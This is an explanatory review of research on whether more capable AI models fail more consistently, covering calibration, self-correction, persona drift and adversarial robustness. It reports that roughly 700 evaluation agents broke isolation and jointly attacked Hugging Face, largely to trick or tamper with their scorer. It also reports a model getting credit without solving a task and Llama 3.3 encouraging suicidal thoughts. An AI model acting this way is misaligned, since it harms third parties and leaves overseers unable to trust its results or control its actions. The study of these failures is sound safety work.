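Hägele and colleagues conclude, as Sohl-Dickstein does, that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

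*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes both the results on size and the conclusion. It points out that error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. Gemma 3's errors became less erratic on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and only slightly more erratic on the hardest. It dismisses the upward trends for Qwen3 as noise. In the artificial task, a small model misses the bottom of the valley because it lacks skill, not because it has a different goal, so the experiment is little evidence of whether a capable AI would pursue a wrong goal.

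The critic's other main objection is that the ratio does not measure coherence in the ordinary sense. A model whose errors were tiny and almost entirely due to variance would score close to 1, but it could still pursue a harmful plan very effectively, because the score describes only its errors. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score 0.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that almost none of the ways a system could change from one moment to the next amount to steadily pursuing a fixed goal. The critic replies, quoting an answer by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none amount to writing grammatical English either, yet language models do so because developers train them to.

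One of the researchers replied under the post, accepted part of the criticism, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured. The team had not studied two other kinds of coherence, which are how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The researcher also agreed that some of the team's writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligent AI.

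The conference abstract still calls the measure "incoherence", but the revised paper calls it "error-incoherence". The revised blog post describes error-incoherence as having an "inconsistent" relationship with model intelligence, and calls its link with longer reasoning the most robust finding. These changes bring the claims closer to the evidence, though the revised paper still says that larger systems are "often" more incoherent.

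Hägele and colleagues also say they would expect consistent errors to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a company trains a customer-service assistant on customers' ratings, and customers prefer cheerful answers to true ones. A more capable assistant would learn to be cheerful more reliably, so its false answers would become more consistent. The researchers believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so their results can't show how capable models fail when there is one.

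### Newer models and reliability

Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 all came out in 2025, and companies have since released several generations of more capable models. The study by Rabanser and colleagues measures reliability rather than error-incoherence, but it covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including newer ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 general research tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks.

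Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service, where an agent has a limited set of possible actions, and barely at all on the open-ended research tasks. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their attempts differ more.

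That would support the view that greater capability reduces stability, but the result could also come from how consistency is scored. A model that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent, so small models may score well partly by failing the same tasks repeatedly. As with error-incoherence, the score can get worse while a model is partway through learning something.

Inconsistency still matters to the people who use an agent. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same 60 out of 100, and the other has a 60% chance of succeeding at each one. The first agent's manager can give the remaining 40 to someone else, while the second agent's manager has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect.

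The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but carry them out in a different order. This need not be a fault. A cook can chop the onions before or after the carrots and still make the same soup. Rabanser and colleagues point out that varied methods can help an agent get round an unexpected obstacle. But the variation can be dangerous when the order matters, as when an agent should back up a database before changing it.

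### The gap between 50% and 80% success

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Its *80% time horizon* is the shorter length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time. A wide gap between the two might mean that the model can do impressive things, but not reliably.

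METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how it estimates both figures from one curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is then 4<sup>1/β</sup> times the 80% horizon. If β is 1, it is 4 times as long, and if β is 0.5, it is 16 times as long.

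In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only about one hour. This ratio of about 12 is larger than random slips alone would produce. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal slip in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8).

Much of the gap comes from a few failures on very easy tasks. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, so the ratio dropped from about 12 to about 4. The 50% horizon fell because the best-fitting curve is steeper without those failures. The hot mess theory predicts this sort of failure on easy tasks, but people also fail at trivial tasks, at a rate of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 according to research that METR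 mentions.

Errors in the estimated task lengths also widen the gap. METR estimates that only 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If a task labelled as one hour takes three, a model that fails it looks less reliable at one-hour tasks than it is.

Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons had moved together for years before they seemed to separate. If the gap is widening, newer models are becoming less reliable relative to what they can sometimes do. But one commenter suspected measurement noise, and METR's own checks lend this some support. When METR left out groups of tasks and predicted the results on them, its predictions were best when it assumed the same β for every model. If β is the same for every model, the ratio between the two horizons has not changed.

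Comparing results across editions of the test could easily create a false trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The two horizons are therefore comparable only when they are calculated from the same tasks by the same method.

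Even then, the gap doesn't show whether a model's failures are erratic or consistent. A model could reach 80% success on tasks of a given length by succeeding in four-fifths of its attempts at every task, or by always succeeding at four-fifths of the tasks and always failing at the rest. METR usually runs each task about eight times, so the results of individual runs could help to distinguish these cases.

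### Seven hundred agents in one attack

During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation made contact with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days, which makes it hard to describe as scattered error. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

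Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents most often joined to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access that the group could share. Cotra (2026), another investigator, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few separate escapes, not large teams.

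If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of doing something this drastic, about 12 would have done so, and they would probably not have chosen the same target. The incident therefore looks more like a consistent error than like the power-plant operator distracted by poetry. Most of the agents worked towards a good score by means that nobody had authorised, which is close to the case in which Hägele and colleagues themselves expect consistent errors to dominate.

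But the 700 agents are not independent pieces of evidence, because they influenced each other. Hundreds joined within hours of one agent's discovery, so the number who joined can't show how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. Most of the activity also came from a single internal model, which the investigators call "highly-persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for only about 5%.

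The incident also can't show whether more capable models fail more consistently, because there was no comparison with weaker models on the same evaluation. Measuring error-incoherence requires repeated attempts from the same starting point, and this attack happened once. But according to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, so the attack was not an isolated lapse.

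A group of agents can be steady even when its individual members are erratic. If one agent in a hundred stumbles on a harmful plan and can pass it on, the group may pursue it more steadily than any member would alone. Averaging a model's answers makes it steadier because the errors cancel out, but when agents interact, their errors can add up instead.

### A test that would separate the views

A better test would account for what a model's failures achieve as well as how much they vary. Two attempts to cheat on an evaluation may use completely different steps but serve the same aim. Comparing only the steps would make these failures look erratic even though their aim is consistent.

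Researchers could give long tasks in a sealed environment to models of several sizes from one family. Only some of the tasks would reward an unwanted shortcut. Each model would attempt each task at least 100 times from the same starting point, without contact with other agents. The researchers would adjust the difficulty so that every model succeeded equally often, because error-incoherence and the consistency score both change with the success rate. People who did not know which model they were judging would then sort the failures by what each failure would have achieved.

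A simple measure of consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen failures served the same aim. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the shares of failures that served each aim, this chance is

*p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>² + …

If a model's failures are spread evenly over ten outcomes, the sum of the squared shares is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If 80% of the failures serve one aim and the rest are spread evenly over four others, the sum is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. Only failures are counted, so solving a hard problem more often doesn't by itself change the result.

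The hot mess theory predicts that this figure will fall as models get larger, even on tasks that reward a shortcut. If capability makes models pursue wrong goals more steadily, the figure should rise. If capability has no effect on that steadiness, the figure should depend on the task and the training, and change little with size. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with agents that can communicate. A large increase only in that version would suggest that the agents in July became so consistent mainly by influencing one another.

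## Whether more capable AI models notice and correct their own errors

A model that makes erratic mistakes can still be dependable if it catches and corrects them. It has to recognise that an answer may be wrong (monitoring) and then replace it with a better one (repair). More capable models are often better at both, but much of the improvement seems to come from how developers train them rather than from their size.

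### Calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer. It says 80% for five of them and 60% for the other five. If it gets four of the first five and three of the second five right, it is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence in each group matches its success rate. If it gets only one of the second five right, it is overconfident in that group by 40 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

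0.5 × |0.8 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.2.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compared models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better calibrated and better at judging whether their own proposed answers were correct. But the researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it computed internally, which chatbot users do not normally see.

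Recent studies ask models to state their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models were 88% confident on average but right only 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Regression to the mean can produce both this pattern and the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

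One test gives a model a person's sex and minimum age, and asks it to guess the person's age at death and say how likely the guess is to be within, for example, five years. American life tables give the true probability. Reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through problems in writing, were about as accurate as ordinary chat models (54.2% against 52.8%) but better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. Greater size did not have the same effect in Llama 3.1, where the version with 70 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 8 billion but worse calibrated (0.185 against 0.142).

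*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 stronger models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were meant to be unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Within each generation, the larger model scored better, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

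The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model can lower its score by answering more questions correctly as well as by better judging which of its answers are right. The perfectly calibrated model in the ten-question example scores 0.20, while a model that is 100% sure of ten right answers scores 0.

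This makes the tie between Gemini and the volunteer misleading. Someone who is right a share *a* of the time and always states *a* as their confidence will score *a*(1 − *a*). That baseline is 0.143 for Gemini, which got 82.7% right, and 0.208 for the volunteer, who got 70.5% right. Gemini scored 28% better than its baseline, and the volunteer scored about 50% better than theirs. The volunteer knew less but was apparently better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though one person can't represent people in general.

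High accuracy also did not ensure good calibration when models had to fill gaps in proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had a calibration error of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower error, 0.13, although its accuracy was 41%. The paper concludes that scale and reasoning ability do not produce good calibration by themselves, and that developers probably have to train models for it.

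Psychologists use metacognitive efficiency to compare the self-monitoring of people with different abilities, but it is hard to apply to language models. An early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that, among four models, the more accurate ones had lower metacognitive efficiency. The revised version explains that the ratio usually used to measure efficiency is not well defined for open-ended questions. With a different measure, the models' ranking changed, and the link with accuracy disappeared on one of two question sets. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models generally monitor themselves better, but the evidence comes from models with under 9 billion parameters and commercial models of undisclosed size.

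### Planted concepts

A model can be well calibrated without detecting anything about its own internal state. For example, it might have learned that long multiplications often go wrong. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) looked for more direct monitoring by altering a model's internal state and asking whether it detected the change.

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found the pattern for a concept such as "dust" by asking a model to talk about dust, recording its activations, and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had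 to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models Lindsey tested, did best. They succeeded in about 20% of trials when he planted a concept at the most effective place and strength. When he planted nothing, the released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some failures were odd, such as when he planted "ocean" and the model denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

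Apart from the two Opus models, performance did not closely follow capability. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, gave so many false alarms that they showed no net ability to detect the concepts. Lindsey ran these experiments before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, so they can't show whether newer models do better.

Planting a concept in a model might simply make it more likely to answer yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this effect in small open models, which also became more likely to answer yes when asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 for the same effect and did not find it.

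Another objection is that models notice something unusual but cannot identify it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a study by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could not reliably name the planted concept and often guessed common words. This is a good objection to calling the ability self-knowledge, but it matters less for stability, because detecting a fault is useful even without identifying it.

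Training can greatly improve detection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also reports that Rivera and Africa trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect these disturbances, and it succeeded 95.5% of the time with no false alarms. The paper cautions that such training may create a mechanism that works only for this task.

Detecting a planted concept is also different from noticing a mistake. Lindsey came closer to testing ordinary error-checking by inserting the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. The model said afterwards that the word had been an accident. But when he also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model can compare its words with what it was about to say. Such a check could catch an accidental word, but not a mistake the model intended to write.

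### Reviewing a finished answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to solve problems, review their answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Its accuracy rose, to 97.5%, only when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. The accuracy of Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two reviews. GPT-4 lost less accuracy, but perhaps only because it changed its answers less often.

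Accurate models have little to gain from a review and a lot to lose. If a model's accuracy is *a*, a review helps only if

(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × *s*,

where *f* is the share of wrong answers it fixes and *s* is the share of right answers it spoils. A model that is right 60% of the time breaks even if *f* is 1.5 times *s*. At 90% accuracy, *f* has to be nine times *s*. A more capable model therefore has to be a more discerning reviewer just to avoid making its answers worse.

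Developers have since trained models to reason at length, often with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. A model that makes a mistake and then fixes it gets the same reward as one that was right all along. Models rarely learn to correct mistakes from human-written examples, because those examples usually contain none.

### The self-correction blind spot

Models can often fix an error in someone else's work that they leave alone in their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed this by placing identical errors, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message, but only 20% when it is in its own answer, has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%.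 Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the errors were the same.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3 models are especially useful for comparison because they can run with or without reasoning. The table shows how often they reached the right answer after Tsui planted an error in their own work. The middle column shows the results when Tsui left reasoning off but added the word "Wait" after the error.

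| Model (billions of parameters) | No reasoning | "Wait" added | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14) | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 (30) | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 (32) | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 (235) | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

When the models did not use reasoning, the largest did best but the second largest did worst. Even the smallest model did far better with reasoning than the largest did without it. The effect of "Wait" shows that the models could already correct most of these errors but usually did not try.

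Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several widely used collections of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Text from reasoning models often contains dozens. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

In the Llama family, the larger model did have a smaller blind spot. Averaged over Tsui's three sets of problems, the blind spot was 90% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 49% for a slightly newer one with 70 billion. After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained versions of both on 600,000 examples of reasoning, the figures were about 21% and 1%. The small model with this training had a smaller blind spot than the large one without it.

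Every problem in this test contained an error, so a model could score well by doubting everything it wrote, including right answers. The blind spot may also matter less for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as if a user had made them, the models fixed only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models knew enough to catch at least that share, but may have been unable to fix many of the others, whether the mistakes were presented as their own or a user's.

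### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An uncorrected mistake stays in the text that a model uses for its next step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words from the list arrived one after another. Almost every model got the first step right, and larger models kept going for longer without a mistake.

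Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong. When the whole record was correct, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and the largest were nearly perfect. They report that accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and that it fell more in larger models. They suggest this is because larger models are better at predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

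With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the likely continuation. Or they may have ignored their earlier answers, since their written reasoning did not refer to them and deleting old turns helped models without reasoning.

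A model can usefully ignore its earlier mistakes without correcting them. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its total properly, even if the total was already wrong. Their test measures whether old mistakes cause new ones, but not whether a model fixes the old ones.

### Recovery from disturbed activations

Lindsey asked models whether they noticed a disturbance. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recover from one while it continued. In one trial, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probabilities while they strengthened an activation pattern related to body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though it included a stray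 reference to a law of optics.

Llama 3.3 restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in about half of those, so it recovered 3.8% of the time. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each recovered less than 1% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues had adjusted the disturbances so that all the models' first attempts were about equally bad. But Llama 3.3 also differed from the others in design or training, so its size may not explain the difference. The count also excludes unannounced recoveries, so the smaller models may have recovered more often than it shows.

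The restarts do not require a model to sense its own activations, because the off-topic text alone can trigger them. When the researchers gave an undisturbed copy of Llama 3.3 the same off-topic openings, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the disturbed model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% for the disturbed model. The disturbance therefore made it harder for the model to notice the problem and to correct it.

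Llama 3.3's performance after the restart is harder to explain. Under continued disturbance, its text scored 8.7 for relevance when it started from nothing, 30.4 when it followed on-topic text, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction. The wording of the correction may have helped, or the model may have had some internal way to resist the disturbance.

Telling Llama 3.3 to stop and return to the topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%, and such instructions had a larger effect on larger models. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but did not make the restarts more successful. In Tsui's study, similar training of the same model produced more right answers. One likely reason is that the errors in Tsui's study were over once written, while the disturbance here kept pushing the model off topic.

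Recovery can also be unwelcome, because safety researchers sometimes adjust activations to make a model more honest. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a helpful adjustment from a harmful one.

### Separating size from training

Few of these studies vary size and training separately. Claude Opus 4 differs from older and smaller Claude models in both. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison, in which turning reasoning on made much more difference than size. But reasoning also gives a model more time to work on its answer, so the benefit may not come from training alone.

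No study here measures how well models of different sizes, with the same training, fix the mistakes they naturally make without spoiling their right answers. To measure this, researchers could take a small and a large model from one family and train a copy of each on the same examples of self-correction. They would adjust the difficulty of the questions so that all four versions got 70 out of 100 right at first, and give each version the same amount of time to review all its answers. The score would be the number of answers fixed minus the number spoiled, as in this invented example:

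| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +1 | +3 |
| Self-correction training | +8 | +16 |

Here, size alone adds 2 right answers and training alone adds 7. Together they add 15, 6 more than the sum of the separate gains. This would suggest that larger models have more ability to correct themselves but need training to use it. If the large model with self-correction training scored only +10, the two gains would just add up. If it scored +8, the same as the small model with the same training, size would bring no benefit once a model had been trained to check its work.

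## Whether more capable AI models keep a steady character under pressure

An AI model can behave well in ordinary tests and then change when a user keeps rejecting its answers, when someone designs an input to mislead it, or when a company trains it further. If capability brings stability, more capable models should change less under the same pressure. Larger models are sometimes more stable, but models of similar size can differ greatly, and much of the difference seems to come from training.

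### The assistant persona

A language model first learns to predict text by many kinds of writers, so it can imitate many characters. In a later stage called post-training, developers teach it to act as one character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly three open models keep to that character: Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

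The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and averaged its activations in each role while it answered a set of questions. The roles differed most along a line from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as consultants and reviewers. When the model behaved normally, its activations lay close to the consultant end. The researchers subtracted the average activations for all the roles from the average for normal behaviour, and called the result the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. For example, Qwen3, playing an economist, wrote that it came from São Paulo.

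Lu and colleagues tested whether models drift without such interference by having other AI models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one of the worst conversations, Llama 3.3 encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user.

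A model's position depended mainly on what the user had just written, though the word "drift" suggests a slow slide. The latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the change since the model's previous reply. Models could also return to their usual range. After a user had Qwen3 play a seller of inside information, requests for ordinary explanations brought it back, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts. This recovery came from the user's choice of questions, not from any check by the model.

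The researchers also tried to prevent drift by setting a floor under the model's position:

*h*′ = *h* + max(τ − *p*, 0) × *v*,

where *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the direction of the axis, *p* is the current position along it and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the intervention adds 2. If the position is 7, it adds nothing. In Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that ask a model to adopt a harmful character, without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. A cut of that size would still leave a prompt that used to work 80% of the time working 32% of the time.

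The three models come from different families, and none was among the most capable of its day, so the study can't show whether capability reduces drift. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models in 324 conversations with users who were considering a premature decision. The models endorsed the decision more strongly when the user was distressed, averaging 31.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 18.6 when the user was neutral. But each model had only 18 conversations in each condition, too few to rank the six reliably.

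### Repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models from seven families a mix of ordinary questions and impossible number puzzles, and told them each time that their answer was wrong. Another model scored the negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10. The score measures only the emotion expressed in the text, so it doesn't show whether a model feels anything.

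Gemma 3 27B's average score for negative emotion rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations contained strong negative emotion, meaning a score of at least 5. Google's Gemini models also had raised scores. For every model from another company, less than 1% of conversations contained strong negative emotion.

Failure alone did not cause the spiral. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", the scores stayed flat, even on impossible puzzles. The model's own earlier replies also contributed. When the researchers kept the rejections but hid those replies, about 14% of the model's responses to the puzzles showed strong negative emotion by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when it could see them. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic, where a record full of mistakes led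 to more mistakes.

Size doesn't explain why Gemma stood out. Soligo and colleagues compared it with Qwen and OLMo models of about 32 billion parameters, and the three were broadly similar before post-training. When the researchers gave each model the neutral opening of a reply to continue, Gemma introduced strong negative emotion in 2% of continuations before post-training and 6% after, while the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models never did. Google's post-training apparently amplified a tendency that the other developers' post-training reduced.

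The researchers nearly eliminated Gemma's strong negative emotion with a little extra training, using 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles to teach it to prefer calm answers to frustrated ones. Strong negative emotion fell from 35% of replies to 0.3%, including on questions unlike the puzzles, and scores in mathematics and reasoning did not fall. The training was less effective once an emotional spiral had begun. When the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of a spiral, 38% of its continuations still showed strong negative emotion, and no model they tested recovered consistently. Models therefore seem to need separate training to resist a disturbance and to recover from one.

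Staying calm is also different from working well. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) found that rejection made a model sound more frustrated and break rules more often, but did not make it worse at correcting arithmetic. The researchers then trained the model on its own correct solutions, written in a calm tone, and on episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. After this training, rejection raised its frustration by 1.78 points less than before. But whether the model could still correct mistakes depended on the error-fixing episodes, so training only for calm might produce a model that stays pleasant but doesn't correct its errors.

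More capable models may fail in a more organised way. Gemma's worst replies collapsed into capital letters and crying emojis, while Gemini 2.5 Flash once said it would no longer respond to messages such as "Wrong". Soligo and colleagues conclude that emotional replies become more coherent with scale, but Gemma and Gemini differ in more than size. Two sizes of Gemma 3 allow a closer comparison, and both could break down almost completely. The worst reply to a puzzle scored 9 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 10 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

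### What developers report about their own models

Some developers now assess the psychological stability of their strongest models and publish the results in system cards, the reports released with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers distress after failed tasks and an assessment by an outside psychiatrist. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic considers the model probably the most psychologically settled it has trained, but reports lapses in its psychological security under persistent probing. *Deconstruct* (2026), a critical commentary on the card for Claude Opus 4.8, quotes Anthropic as calling that model "the most consistent model we have tested" in its welfare evaluations.

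These are self-assessments by the company that trained the models, chose most of the tests and sells the product. A model that has learned to sound secure will do well in an interview about its security, even if it doesn't behave steadily when a task goes wrong. Evidence from inside the model is harder to dismiss. *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, a blog post by the company Vellum, describes one such result from the Mythos Preview card. As the model failed repeatedly at a task, an internal signal associated with desperation rose, then dropped sharply once the model found a way to get credit without solving the problem. If that account is right, even a model that its maker calls settled can cut corners under pressure.

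Interview answers can also depend on what a model has just read. *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that Opus 5 put the chance that it deserves moral consideration at 41%, but at 15 to 35% after Anthropic gave it internal documents. Changing an estimate in response to evidence is reasonable, though the post objects that these documents unfairly biased the answer.

A steadier model can still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model and also the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". If a model misbehaves a third as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time, the total damage more than triples.

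It is doubtful whether psychiatric terms apply to any of this. Clarke (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a conference abstract, argues that people can have mental illnesses, that a future general AI would be a person, and that it could therefore have one too. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which many philosophers would reject and which concerns future systems rather than Gemma. Mental disorders in people also usually last for weeks or years, while Gemma's spirals built up within a single conversation. The newsletter AI Fire reports that the psychiatrist who assessed Mythos Preview found a "healthy neurotic organization". A label like that would be useful if it predicted the model's behavior in later tasks. Until someone shows that it does, "distress-like" is a safer description.

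### Adversarial inputs

Some inputs are designed to make a model fail. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared how well models of different sizes resisted such inputs, using two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, trained to classify text. On one simple task, larger models resisted no better than smaller ones. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool when classifying film reviews, but not when classifying spam. In a separate test of whether attacks could get harmful answers from chat versions of Qwen2.5, larger models resisted better.

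A likely reason for this unevenness is that ordinary training rewards a model for handling ordinary inputs. A larger model can get better at these without learning anything about the strange inputs an attacker looks for. The paper points out that models released to the public are usually also trained on examples of attacks, so its comparisons of size alone are not realistic.

With image-recognition models, the trend is smoother. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted this formula to many models:

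attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log<sub>10</sub>(number of parameters).

A model with 100 million parameters would fail about 34% of the time and one with a billion about 21%, so each 13-point drop in the failure rate requires a model ten times as large. But some of the disturbances were random noise or ordinary distortions, which are easier to withstand than inputs tailored to a particular model.

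More reasoning time can help a model resist attacks without making the model larger. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering. The success rate fell towards zero for many kinds of attack, even though the models had no special training against them, but there were important exceptions.

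Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning made the models less robust. One possible reason is that every extra step is another chance for harmful text to appear, and an attacker who can read the steps will find that text even if the final answer is harmless.

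The benefit of reasoning also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps already robust models most, and that model size does not explain the difference. Reasoning apparently helps a model resist an attack more when the attack resembles something in its training data.

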